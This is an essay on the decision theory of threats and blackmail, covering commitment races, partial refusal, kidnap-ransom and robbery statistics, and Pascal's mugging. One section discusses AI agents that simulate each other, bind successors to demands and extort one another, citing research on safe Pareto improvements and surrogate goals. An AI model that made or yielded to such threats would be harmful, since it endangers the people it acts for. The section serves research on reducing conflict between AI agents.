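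Defenders of updatelessness point out that an updateless agent can safely learn anything about a blackmailer, because she will react as her earlier self would have wanted. But her earlier self had to choose that reaction while knowing much less about blackmailers. If she lets her choice depend on what she learns, she can avoid a disaster, but blackmailers can exploit her by making sure she learns that they are stubborn. Ignoring what she learns prevents this exploitation, but then she may refuse someone who would have carried out the threat. She can't escape this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what she had learned.

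It isn't clear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. An agent who stakes everything on her early beliefs may win a great deal if they are right and be ruined if they are wrong. Always adapting would avoid ruin, but she might lose most of what she owns to bullies.

A common suggestion is to commit to a fair demand and punish anyone who asks for more. DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. You aren't choosing your policy in response to theirs, because you don't want them to exploit you, and they may reason the same way. A commenter on a later LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin about threats adds that some things could favour victims, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but that others could favour the people who threaten them. In a street robbery, the mugger has an advantage because you risk your life by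 refusing, which is usually much worse than the prison sentence he risks.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a way to limit the damage. Each side commits without looking at the other's commitment, but asks for about half and punishes the other only in proportion to the overlap between their demands. If both claim 51% of a pie, each still gets 47% after the punishments. Within days, the author found a possible flaw. Each side might do better by making an exception for opponents who had locked themselves into a large demand without knowing about the exception, and locking yourself in could then be the best strategy again. The proposal also requires punishments that can be made small, so it doesn't suit a mugger who threatens to shoot.

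### Telling a threat from an offer

A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) points out that a bank also tells you to pay your mortgage or lose your house. Someone who ignored every demand that came with a warning would soon lose their home, so a policy of refusing threats needs a way to tell them apart from demands like the bank's.

Under one proposed test, an action is a threat if the other party wouldn't take it knowing that you would ignore them. A mugger who only wants wallets wouldn't point a gun at someone he knew would never hand one over, so he is making a threat. A bank would still repossess a borrower's house, because it can sell the house to recover its money, so it isn't making a threat. A baker who won't give you bread unless you pay would keep the bread anyway, so she is making an offer.

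The test fits the usual reason for treating threats differently. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, whereas successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you.

The test should be applied from before the encounter began. Suppose a mugger shoots people who refuse so that they can't identify him to the police. Once you have refused, shooting you is in his interest, so he may seem more like the bank. But if he had known that you would refuse, he wouldn't have approached you and would have had no witness to silence, so he is still making a threat.

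Natural dangers also pass the test. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, because it would roll towards you whatever your policy was. Another of Samin's commenters worries that this gives people a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that you should swerve for a boulder that nobody sent, but not for one that exists because somebody expected you to swerve. Companies may already do something like imitating a boulder when they send complaints to staff who have no authority to offer a refund.

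A mugger could make himself look like a boulder by acting too drunk or crazy to care what happens to him. If you pay only muggers who seem crazy, sane ones will learn to act crazy. But if you refuse them all, you will sometimes refuse a man who really is crazy. A commenter on *Random thoughts on game theory* recalls a house guest who did several thousand dollars of damage. The guest seemed unstable enough to take revenge for years, so the commenter let the matter drop. The commenter doesn't expect many people to imitate the guest, because anyone who seems that unstable also loses friends who could help with jobs and housing. A mugger who acts crazy for two minutes in front of a stranger doesn't risk losing those friends.

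The test may give the wrong answer in some ordinary disputes. A landlord who evicts you so that she can let your flat to someone else isn't threatening you, since she would do it even if she knew you would never pay. But suppose she has no other applicants. Evicting you will cost her $2,000 and leave the flat empty, and she does it only so that her other tenants keep paying. If she knew that evictions had no effect on whether any of her tenants paid, she wouldn't evict you. The test counts this as a threat, although you owe her the rent and most people would say you should pay it.

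The same commenter also describes a threat in the other direction. A landlord tried to charge the commenter's household for things that weren't their fault. Going to court over a few hundred dollars would have cost the household more than it could win, but the commenter threatened to do it anyway, and the landlord backed down. A landlord who never gave in to threats would have kept the money. In both disputes, the test correctly identifies who is using a costly action to influence someone else, but not who is in the right. Decision theory can't settle that, because it is supposed to work for agents with any values.

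Samin accepts some surprising consequences of refusing threats. Samin calls taxes "somewhat threat-shaped", though people may have good reason to want everyone to pay them. Samin also thinks punishments that exist only to deter crime wouldn't work on a population of smarter agents. A commenter replies that the state would still have a reason to carry out its punishments, to influence everyone else. This seems right for a single citizen, since a government that taxes millions of people won't abandon a tax because one of them is known to ignore it.

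### Refusing some of the time

A victim can pay some of the time instead of always paying or always refusing. Samin suggests giving in often enough to avoid most of the harm, but too rarely to make the threat worthwhile.

The method comes from Yudkowsky's fiction, which applies it to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose there is $10 to divide and you consider $5 each fair, but the other player offers you only $4. You accept with a probability just under 5/6. You still get $4 most of the time, but the other player, who keeps $6 when you accept, averages slightly less than the $5 that a fair offer would have brought.

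The same method works for a mugger who can tell how likely you are to pay. He has no reason to rob you if that chance is at most *c*/*w*, his cost per attempt divided by the value of the wallet. If the wallet is worth $100 and an attempt costs him $20, you can pay up to 20% of the time without giving him a reason to rob you.

This saves you little if you meet a stubborn mugger. With the earlier figures for a mugger who shoots 1% of refusers, your average loss is

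0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,020

That is a fifth less than the $100,000 you would lose by always refusing, but about 800 times the $100 you would lose by always paying. If he shoots everyone who refuses, you have an 80% chance of dying.

Partial refusal is much more useful if carrying out the threat also hurts the mugger. With *k* again standing for what shooting someone costs him, and *s* for the chance that he shoots a refuser, robbing you stops being profitable when your chance of paying is at most

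(*c* + *s* × *k*) / (*w* + *s* × *k*)

In the table, *s* stays at 1%. The last column shows the case where every mugger who isn't stubborn can read your policy and stays away when robbing you wouldn't be profitable.

| Cost to the mugger of shooting someone | Highest chance of paying that still deters him | Your average loss to a stubborn mugger | Better than always paying if stubborn muggers are fewer than |
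|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $80,020 | 1 in 800 |
| $100,000 | About 93% | About $7,400 | About 1 in 74 |
| $1 million | About 99% | About $890 | About 1 in 9 |

Always refusing is better than always paying only if fewer than 1 mugger in 1,000 are stubborn. So partial refusal is hardly better than outright refusal when shooting costs the mugger nothing. If shooting costs him $1 million, you can refuse less than 1% of the time, and that policy is worthwhile even if a tenth of muggers ignore it.

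The improvement is even greater in mechanical blackmail, where a refusal costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. Refusing about one letter in 1,000 is enough to make blackmailing you unprofitable. If a stubborn blackmailer writes to you anyway, you lose about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if you always refuse. Partial refusal is better than always paying as long as fewer than half of blackmailers are stubborn.

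These figures hold only if the blackmailer cannot foresee your random choice. If you roll a die and she can predict how it will land, she will write only when you are going to pay. You would then never suffer the $1,000,000 loss, but you would pay her 999 times in 1,000. Always refusing is the better policy against a predictor that good.

You also have to keep to the first roll of the die. If you roll again whenever the mugger repeats his demand, a 20% chance of paying becomes an 89% chance after ten demands. One of Samin's commenters found a similar weakness in the ultimatum game. Someone could ask for $9 of the $10, which you would accept about half the time, and offer an even split whenever you refused. They would get $7 on average. Samin's answer is to reject all early offers and roll only after the other side has made its best one, but a victim at gunpoint can't bargain for that long.

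A more serious difficulty is that a street mugger can't tell someone who pays 99% of the time from someone who always pays. He can only go by how often people in general refuse, so the population thresholds and free riders matter again. Victims also know little about muggers' payoffs. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. That is poor advice in a street robbery, because victims would be risking their lives just because they lacked that information.

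*Random thoughts on game theory* imagines someone who holds the launch buttons for the US nuclear arsenal and demands your wallet. Even a 1% chance of refusing would be an appalling risk to take for $100, unless that policy almost completely prevented such demands. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could announce such a policy without getting arrested for gambling with lives.

The method also doesn't end commitment races. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a plan called *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in 2026. In a comment on it, Samin suggested that smart agents would solve the problem by giving in only part of the time. DiGiovanni agreed that threatening someone known to follow this policy would be irrational, but replied that a threatener may already have committed while expecting some other policy. Partial refusal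 does make such a mistake less harmful. In mechanical blackmail, a stubborn blackmailer and a victim who refuses one letter in 1,000 will usually both avoid disaster.

### Agents that can read each other

Recent research on these problems mostly concerns software agents, because one program can read or simulate another far more accurately than a mugger can read a stranger. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can inspect the other's program before it acts. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can be written to cooperate only if it verifies that the other will cooperate too, which an ordinary player can't do.

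This kind of openness doesn't necessarily protect victims, even when both sides can read each other perfectly. A program can ignore what it reads and always act the same way, so any equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when programs play it. The blackmail table has two equilibria, one in which the blackmailer is selective and you refuse, and one in which she is stubborn and you pay. If you switched to refusing in the second, you would lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, and she would gain nothing by becoming selective.

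Being able to predict other agents can create threats that nobody would otherwise make. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation helps them cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. In mechanical blackmail, for example, a blackmailer might never dare to write to anyone unless she could simulate her victims and pick out the ones who pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps agents extort each other as well as trust each other.

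The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives an example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may make the demand before either finds out. The agenda aims to find "safe Pareto improvements" rather than agreement on a fair share. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

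One such change is a surrogate goal. Suppose muggers rob delivery robots by threatening to smash them. The owner reprograms a robot to treat a threat to burst its red balloon as seriously as a threat to smash the robot. The robot still hands over its parcels as often as before, so a mugger loses nothing by threatening the balloon, and he avoids a long sentence for destroying an expensive machine. When the robot refuses and the mugger carries out his threat, the owner loses a balloon instead of the robot.

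The mugger will go along with this only if the robot doesn't refuse more often now that it has only a balloon to lose. Otherwise, he will go back to threatening the robot itself. The agenda treats this as an open problem, because agents who expect to lose little from conflict have a reason to demand more. Working out whether a safe improvement exists can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards, and find fast methods for some versions of the problem and evidence that others are computationally hard.

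*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on large language models. Its test scenarios, which include an airline that threatens to cancel a route, specify how much the target would lose by giving in and how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Surrogate goals make failed threats less harmful but don't make threats rarer, and the robot in the example loses as many parcels as before. They also do little for a human victim, because she can't make herself fear for a balloon as much as for her life.

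## What ransom refusals and real robberies show

The examples so far used invented chances of being mugged and shot, but real figures exist for similar threats. Some governments have refused for decades to pay ransoms to terrorists while others have paid, and American crime surveys cover thousands of robberies in which victims resisted or complied. These records give rough values for *t_refuse* / *t_pay*, a refuser's risk of being threatened divided by a payer's, and some indication of *s*, the chance that the threatener harms someone who refuses.

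A kidnapper learns about a country's policy from the news and from earlier ransoms, so if refusal deters him, it does so through ordinary cause and effect. A government that followed CDT could therefore also refuse in order to deter kidnappers. FDT's case for refusing a mugger assumes that known refusers face fewer threats. The records can test that assumption, but they can't test FDT itself.

### Whether refusing ransoms prevents kidnappings

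The United States adopted its no-concessions policy without much planning. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about the demand, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts how Nixon's answer became general policy.

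*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the main evidence that such a policy works. It applies a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to change at particular dates to three groups of countries that gave in to kidnappers at different rates. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. A country that would suffer 100 kidnappings if it refused would therefore suffer 164 to 187 if it conceded, which puts *t_refuse* / *t_pay* between about 0.53 and 0.61. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%, so the ratio was between about 0.64 and 0.79.

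By these estimates, refusal prevents at most about half of the kidnappings that a payer would suffer. This is a large benefit for a government, but the refusal rule requires a much larger reduction in street muggings. If muggers want a $100 wallet and shoot 1% of refusers, the ratio has to be below 0.001.

However, the countries in the comparison didn't follow pure policies. According to Jenkins, between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages, 10.4% with British hostages and 23.8% with hostages from ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The American and British governments, the "refusers", may not have made those concessions themselves. A government that never gave in might deter more kidnappers, if they believed it would refuse.

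Estimates of the harm done by a single concession also vary. Sandler describes paying as trading one hostage for another, because kidnappers take about one more person for each one they release in return for a concession, according to Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*. Earlier, Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, had found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, give the earlier estimate as two to three more abductions per concession. At that rate, a government that always paid would face ever more kidnappings. A government that conceded a quarter of the time would avoid this, because each concession would lead to fewer than one new concession on average.

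By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most hostages, with 225. Britain, which also refuses, had 137, compared with 143 for France and 148 for Italy. Britain, France and Italy have similar populations, so if refusal halved the risk, Britain should have had far fewer hostages than the other two, unless many more Britons were within kidnappers' reach.

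That exception could matter a great deal. Jenkins points out that kidnappers in North Africa may take more French citizens because more French citizens are there. A single incident in Niger added 22 people to one count of Italian hostages. To work out *t_refuse* and *t_pay* from such totals, you would need to know how many people from each country were in dangerous places and for how long.

Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same groups of countries over time. But kidnappings and concessions can rise together even if concessions aren't the cause. In the years after 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons. Jenkins concludes that there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it. Paying could have the stronger effect if kidnappers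 notice a ransom more readily than a refusal.

### Kidnappers who don't respond to the policy

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about a government's policy, may not believe it or may not care. Of 356 Americans in a database of terrorist kidnappings from 1970 to 2016, 18 were taken by remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably did not know the American policy. As for belief, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages in Lebanon released, and Lebanese groups kidnapped more people while the sales went on.

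Unknown people, apparently mostly criminal gangs after cash, carried out another 118 of the 356 kidnappings. The American policy binds only the government. Families and employers can pay, so a gang has no reason to care what the president says. Terrorists who want publicity can get it from a hostage whether or not anyone pays. Sandler accepts this too. He told Horner that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, but that conceding would make matters worse.

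Some gangs seize any foreigner they can and sell the captive to a terrorist group. If they learn a hostage's nationality only after the kidnapping, it can't affect whom they take. In that case, they are like the mugger who robs whoever comes along next.

Refusal can also shift the danger to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one in 1970. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused, so Brazil's experience isn't clear evidence that giving in invites further threats. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins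 attributes this mostly to the destruction of the groups responsible, which these governments often achieved by brutal means.

### What happens to the hostages

Ransom policy is more clearly connected to whether hostages survive. By New America's count, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. The contrast remains when ISIS is considered alone. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

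Jenkins reports similar figures from a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of their British ones and 12% of their non-American Western hostages. Combining these rates with the estimates from Brandt and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether refusal saves lives. The table starts from 100 abductions under a policy of paying.

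| Policy and death rate | Abductions | Hostages killed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, with the rate for non-American Westerners | 100 | 12 |
| Refuse, with the British rate | 53 to 61 | 17 to 20 |
| Refuse, with the American rate | 53 to 61 | 25 to 29 |

With the American rate, refusal prevents about 40 to 47 abductions but leads to 13 to 17 more deaths. If each death is as bad as losing $10 million, and a payer would pay a ransom in every abduction, refusing would break even at a ransom of about $1.3 million to $1.7 million. With the British rate, it would break even at about $500,000 to $800,000. These figures leave out the suffering of captivity and the attacks that terrorists could fund with the ransoms, both of which count in favour of refusing.

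But the death rates probably overstate the effect of refusal. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, whose country was at war with them. Some also make demands they know a government will reject so that they can blame it for the murder. Kidnappers who weren't jihadists killed only 6% of their British hostages, although the British government's policy was the same. Jenkins thinks some of those kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private sources. So 47% isn't a good value of *s* for a kidnapper interested only in money, and it fits a mugger even less well, because a mugger has no audience to impress.

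France's experience is slightly more informative, because its policy changed. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that rescue attempt. But more rescue attempts would have put hostages in danger even if France had kept paying as before. The hostage died in 20% of attempts to rescue people from jihadists.

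The evidence on kidnapping supports refusal more strongly for a government than for a hostage who cares only about herself, because a government can consider the people its refusal protects from future kidnappings.

### Italy's freeze on families' assets

A government can refuse to pay and still leave families free to do so. Italy tried to close this gap in March 1991 with a law that automatically froze the assets of a kidnapping victim and the victim's close relatives, which magistrates could previously do at their discretion. The law also restricted kidnap insurance. In principle, this outside enforcement applied to everyone, so no family could free ride on the refusals of others.

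The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reports that official figures suggest the law greatly reduced kidnapping, but the timing makes this doubtful. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) focuses on the Calabrian mafia but compiles records of kidnappings for ransom throughout Italy.

| Period | Kidnappings | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–84 | 511 | 46 |
| 1985–94 | 102 | 10 |

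Kidnapping had fallen by more than three-quarters before the law could have had much effect, and it largely disappeared after 1994. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation for the decline. They give more weight to politicians' fear of losing votes over kidnappings, which the new private television channels covered intensely, and to tougher policing. Police and soldiers had better ways of finding kidnappers, imprisoned kidnappers lost privileges, and at Luino armed forces killed an entire gang before a planned abduction. Drug trafficking also offered gangs a safer income.

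Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid despite the law, some of them from secret state funds. A kidnapper who knew this had less reason to believe that his next victim's family couldn't pay. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) takes the more favourable view that limiting a family's ability to pay makes the crime less frequent, but warns of unintended effects on deaths and on how long hostages are held.

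The evidence on time in captivity is mixed. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 people kidnapped in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found that captivity was significantly shorter after the 1991 law. In Italy as a whole, average captivity rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, then fell to 74 in the 1990s. But Barbieri and Mete found that kidnappings grew longer while the law was being prepared and coming into force, perhaps because gangs and the state were each trying to outlast the other.

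The Sardinian study also covers only survivors, leaving out 28 victims who died. This could make the law look less harmful than it was. If a gang holds a hostage whose family can't raise the money and eventually kills him, his long captivity isn't counted, which lowers the average length of captivity in the data.

Changes in sentencing make it hard to tell whether the freeze led to more deaths or affected *s*. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015), which covers Italy from 1960 to 2012, finds that deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, because murder then added less to a kidnapper's sentence. Deaths became less common again after Italy increased the penalty for killing a hostage.

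Paying did not guarantee safety. Gangs released 440 of the 654 victims whose fates Barbieri and Mete could trace, while 79 died, 94 were rescued and 41 escaped. Kidnappers took Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988, and his family paid a billion lire that August, roughly a million euros in today's money. The gang called it a first instalment and demanded two billion more. Casella spent 743 days in captivity before he freed himself. The simple rule for refusing assumes that payment ends the threat, but in this case it did not.

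### What happens when victims resist robbers

Crime surveys record what people did once they had met a robber and what happened next. They therefore contain no information about *t_refuse* or *t_pay*, and can't show whether being a refuser keeps muggers away. They might still show how dangerous it is to refuse.

Cook (1986), in *Relationship Between Victim Resistance and Injury in Noncommercial Robbery*, examined 1,470 robberies from the 1970s involving a weapon and at least one male robber. Victims who didn't resist were about twice as likely to escape without being attacked. However, Kleck and DeLone (1993), in *Victim Resistance and Offender Weapon Effects in Robbery*, analysed more than 4,500 robberies from 1979 to 1985 and found that self-protection of any kind seemed to make a robber less likely to get what he wanted. Victims who resisted with a gun also seemed less likely to be hurt,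 but those who fought with their bare hands seemed more likely to be.

Figures for 1994 show why resistance can look attractive. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Estimated percent of violent victimizations in which victim took self-protective measures* (1996), 58.8% of people whom strangers robbed or tried to rob did something to protect themselves. The share was 43.2% when the robber succeeded and 84.5% when he failed. Working backwards from these percentages and the matching ones for injury gives approximate outcomes for each group.

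| Victims of robbery by strangers | Lost property | Suffered an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Protected themselves | 46% | 29% |
| Did not | 86% | 29% |

Overall, robbers took something in about 62% of these cases and injured the victim in about 29%. Rand (1995), *Effects of Offender Weapon Use and Victim Self-Defense on Robbery Outcomes*, reports similar figures for 1987–92, when strangers completed two-thirds of their robberies and hurt a third of their victims.

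We can't conclude that resisting saves your property at no extra risk, because people choose whether to resist after seeing the robber. They may resist when he looks weak or nervous, or when help is near, and he might have failed in those cases anyway. A victim who manages to draw a gun has probably had more warning than one who already has a gun pointed at her. "Self-protection" also covers far more than refusing to hand over a wallet, including running away, which a victim can do after paying.

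The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because many victims fight only after a robber has attacked them. In an invented example where resistance has no effect on whether robbers attack, they attack 200 of 1,000 victims at once, and half of those victims fight back. Of the 800 they don't attack, 80 resist. Robbers therefore attack 100 of the 180 people who resist (56%), but only 100 of the 820 who don't (12%). Anyone who looked only at these totals would think that resisting made an attack more than four times as likely. Cook recognises this problem and concludes that the data can't show whether victims who fight back are using poor judgement.

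The 1994 figures also give a rough idea of how much resistance muggers will tolerate. Robbers who failed 38% of the time would still make money on $100 wallets if each attempt cost them less than $62. Strangers still found robbery worth attempting even though more than half of victims protected themselves in some way.

To decide whether to refuse, a victim needs to know how much refusing adds to her risk of death. Suppose resisting really does cut her chance of losing a $100 wallet from 86% to 46%, which is worth $40 to her. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, an added risk of 1 in 250,000 would cancel that benefit. A survey of a few thousand robberies couldn't detect a difference that small, and it leaves out everyone who died, because it relies on victims' own accounts.

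## Pascal's mugging and the policy of ignoring huge promises

The stranger in Pascal's mugging has no weapon, and the chance that his story is true is far too small to measure, so he relies entirely on the size of the stakes he describes.

In Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the stranger demands $5 and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. One arrow means exponentiation, and each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. The number in the threat, with four arrows, is vastly larger still.

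The problem arises because a mugger can promise a huge number in a few words. On one standard way of assigning probabilities, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its starting probability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains that a promise to save 10^100 lives causes no problem if describing the mugger's powers takes more than 332 bits, because the chance that he has them is then below about 1 in 10^100. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks the 1,000 quadrillion happy days in Bostrom's version are too few to show the difficulty. But the mugger could instead promise to save 10 to the power of 10^100 lives, which takes hardly any longer to describe.

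Even when there is no mugger, every action has some tiny chance of affecting vast numbers of people. If those numbers grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum over possible outcomes doesn't converge, and expected utility can't guide any choice.

Smaller numbers are enough to test FDT. In an invented example, a stranger promises to save lives in another universe in return for $5. You put the chance that he is genuine at one in 100 quintillion (1 in 10^20), however many lives he promises, and you value each life at $10 million. If he promises to save a quadrillion people, his promise is worth

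10^15 × $10,000,000 / 10^20 = $100

So paying him seems to gain you $95 on average.

### Guns and bananas

*Pascal's Muggle Pays* (Mowshowitz, 2017) uses FDT to argue for keeping the $5. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to someone with a gun. If people also paid muggers who pointed bananas at them, muggers would use bananas. A stranger with a story about another universe is like the mugger with a banana, and paying him will lead more people to try the same thing.

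An FDT agent therefore counts the strangers her policy would attract. Suppose a refuser meets one stranger with a huge promise in her life, who would approach her whatever her policy, while a payer meets 1,000. The other 999 are all liars who came because she pays. The payer gives away $5,000, but her chance of meeting a genuine stranger is no higher, so her expected return is still $100. The policy of paying loses $4,900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses.

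A CDT agent can take some of this into account. If paying one stranger would cause others to hear about it, she counts that against paying. If she already attracts 1,000 strangers, she divides her probability that any one of them is genuine by 1,000, values his promise at 10 cents and refuses. But if only one stranger ever comes, because strangers predicted that she would refuse, she values his promise at $100 again and pays. An FDT agent still refuses, because she also counts the liars who stayed away.

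One commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubts that a payer would attract anyone. Even if you announced online that you pay such strangers, probably no reader would both want to cheat you and be able to reach you for less than $5. A payer who did attract liars could stop paying after the first few. The estimate of 999 extra strangers may therefore be far too high.

The argument allows for paying a stranger who can prove his powers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger responds to a refusal by opening a gap in the sky, and Mowshowitz would pay him at that point. Ordinary liars can't do that, and anyone who can has easier ways to get $5, so a policy of paying only after such a display attracts hardly any liars.

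### Raising the promise

Liars can take no more than everything you own, but a stranger can promise as much as he likes. If *V* is the value of his promise, *p* the chance that a payer ever meets a genuine stranger, *n* the number of strangers she meets and *w* what each of them wants, paying is the better policy whenever

*p* × *V* > *n* × *w*

The table uses the same figures as before. The last column supposes that liars take everything a payer has, which is $1 million.

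| Lives promised | Expected value of the promise | One stranger, $5 | 1,000 strangers, $5,000 | Liars take $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $100 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 quintillion | $100,000 | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| 100 quintillion | $10 million | Pay | Pay | Pay |

So the banana argument means the stranger has to promise her more, but a large enough promise would still persuade her. A commenter put this objection to Mowshowitz, who gave three answers. One is that he chose his way of making decisions before he met any stranger, when he considered genuine offers too improbable to matter, and shouldn't abandon it just because someone has now made a claim. Another is that the ordinary rules of probability often make claims of enormous influence much less probable. Both may be right, but they depend on giving the stranger's claim a very low probability, and a CDT agent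 who gave it the same probability would refuse too.

The remaining answer does use FDT. If people in other universes count, so do their decisions, and those whose decisions are linked to yours would also pay liars. Mowshowitz gives no figures, but an example shows how the idea can work. Suppose that in a universe of *N* people, all linked to you, a policy of paying costs each person $5,000. A genuine offer there would save all *N* lives, each valued at $10 million. Paying is the better policy only if more than 1 in 2,000 such universes contains a genuine offer, whatever *N* is. The stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because a larger population also loses more to liars.

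This works only if most of those people are linked to you and you care about their money. The stranger can also avoid it by promising something that doesn't involve more people, such as a single moment of unimaginable pleasure.

Threats are different because a genuine being might make them only to people who pay. The rule for armed robbery was to refuse only if *t_refuse* / *t_pay* is less than *w* / (*s* × *L*). In Yudkowsky's original version, the stranger can make *L* as large as he likes, which brings the second ratio arbitrarily close to zero. Unless refusing prevents every genuine threat, he can always name a threat large enough to make paying the better policy.

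However, that rule assumes that people are safe once you have paid. Suppose one genuine being in 1,000 would kill them even if you paid, and that every genuine being carries out its threats against refusers. Payers then risk *L* too, so a larger *L* no longer favours paying. Refusing is better if refusers face fewer than one genuine threat for every 1,000 that payers face. FDT matters here because your policy changes how many vast threats are made. But it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how beings outside our universe choose their victims.

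### Making a plan beforehand

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to test whether planning ahead is enough. Pascal has lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who reason as he does. Pascal agrees to choose a plan now and bind himself to it. But he judges plans by the same probabilities and values as before, so he plans to accept every offer that looks good enough. He is delighted to hear about the gang because he expects to profit from each member.

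In Russell's example, Pascal doesn't count the extra liars his plan would attract, so the example isn't a complete test of FDT. It does show that committing in advance makes no difference if you expect to approve of the same offers later.

Arnauld then suggests that Pascal allow for mistakes. Suppose half of muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest, half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, and Pascal's guesses about which kind he faces are no better than chance. The average chance of honesty is then about 1 in 2 × 10^16, whichever kind he guesses. If a mugger he takes for the more honest kind offers 1.5 × 10^16 happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, Pascal values the offer at 1.5 days. At the average chance it is worth only 0.75, so he should plan to refuse. If he takes the mugger for the less honest kind, the offer has to be 10,000 times larger to tempt him. Such an offer is worth over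 7,500 days at the average chance, so he should plan to accept offers from the muggers he trusts least.

In a more realistic model, Pascal should divide his estimate by 225 when he thinks a mugger has a 1 in 10^12 chance of being honest. That protects him from an offer that seems worth 100 times his wallet, but not from one that seems worth 1,000 times his wallet. Russell finds that the correction is always finite, so a mugger can always overcome it by promising more.

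### Limits on value and probability

The simplest way to stop the bidding is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing could be worth more to you than saving a quadrillion lives, no stranger's promise in the invented example is worth more than $100. A CDT agent facing a single stranger still pays $5, while an FDT agent who would attract 1,000 strangers, at a total cost of $5,000, refuses. With a limit of less than 50 trillion lives, the promise is worth less than $5 and both refuse. With a limit of more than 50 quadrillion, a large enough promise is worth more than $5,000 and both pay. The banana argument changes the decision only when the limit is between those two values.

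FDT can't supply a limit on utility, because it takes an agent's values as given. Mowshowitz grants that limited utility would solve the problem, but doesn't think utility should be very limited. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent who reached her limit would have no reason to do anything more, and might starve. Her utility could instead approach the limit without reaching it, so that she always had something to gain. It would still be hard to choose a limit for someone who wants to reduce suffering in a population that keeps growing.

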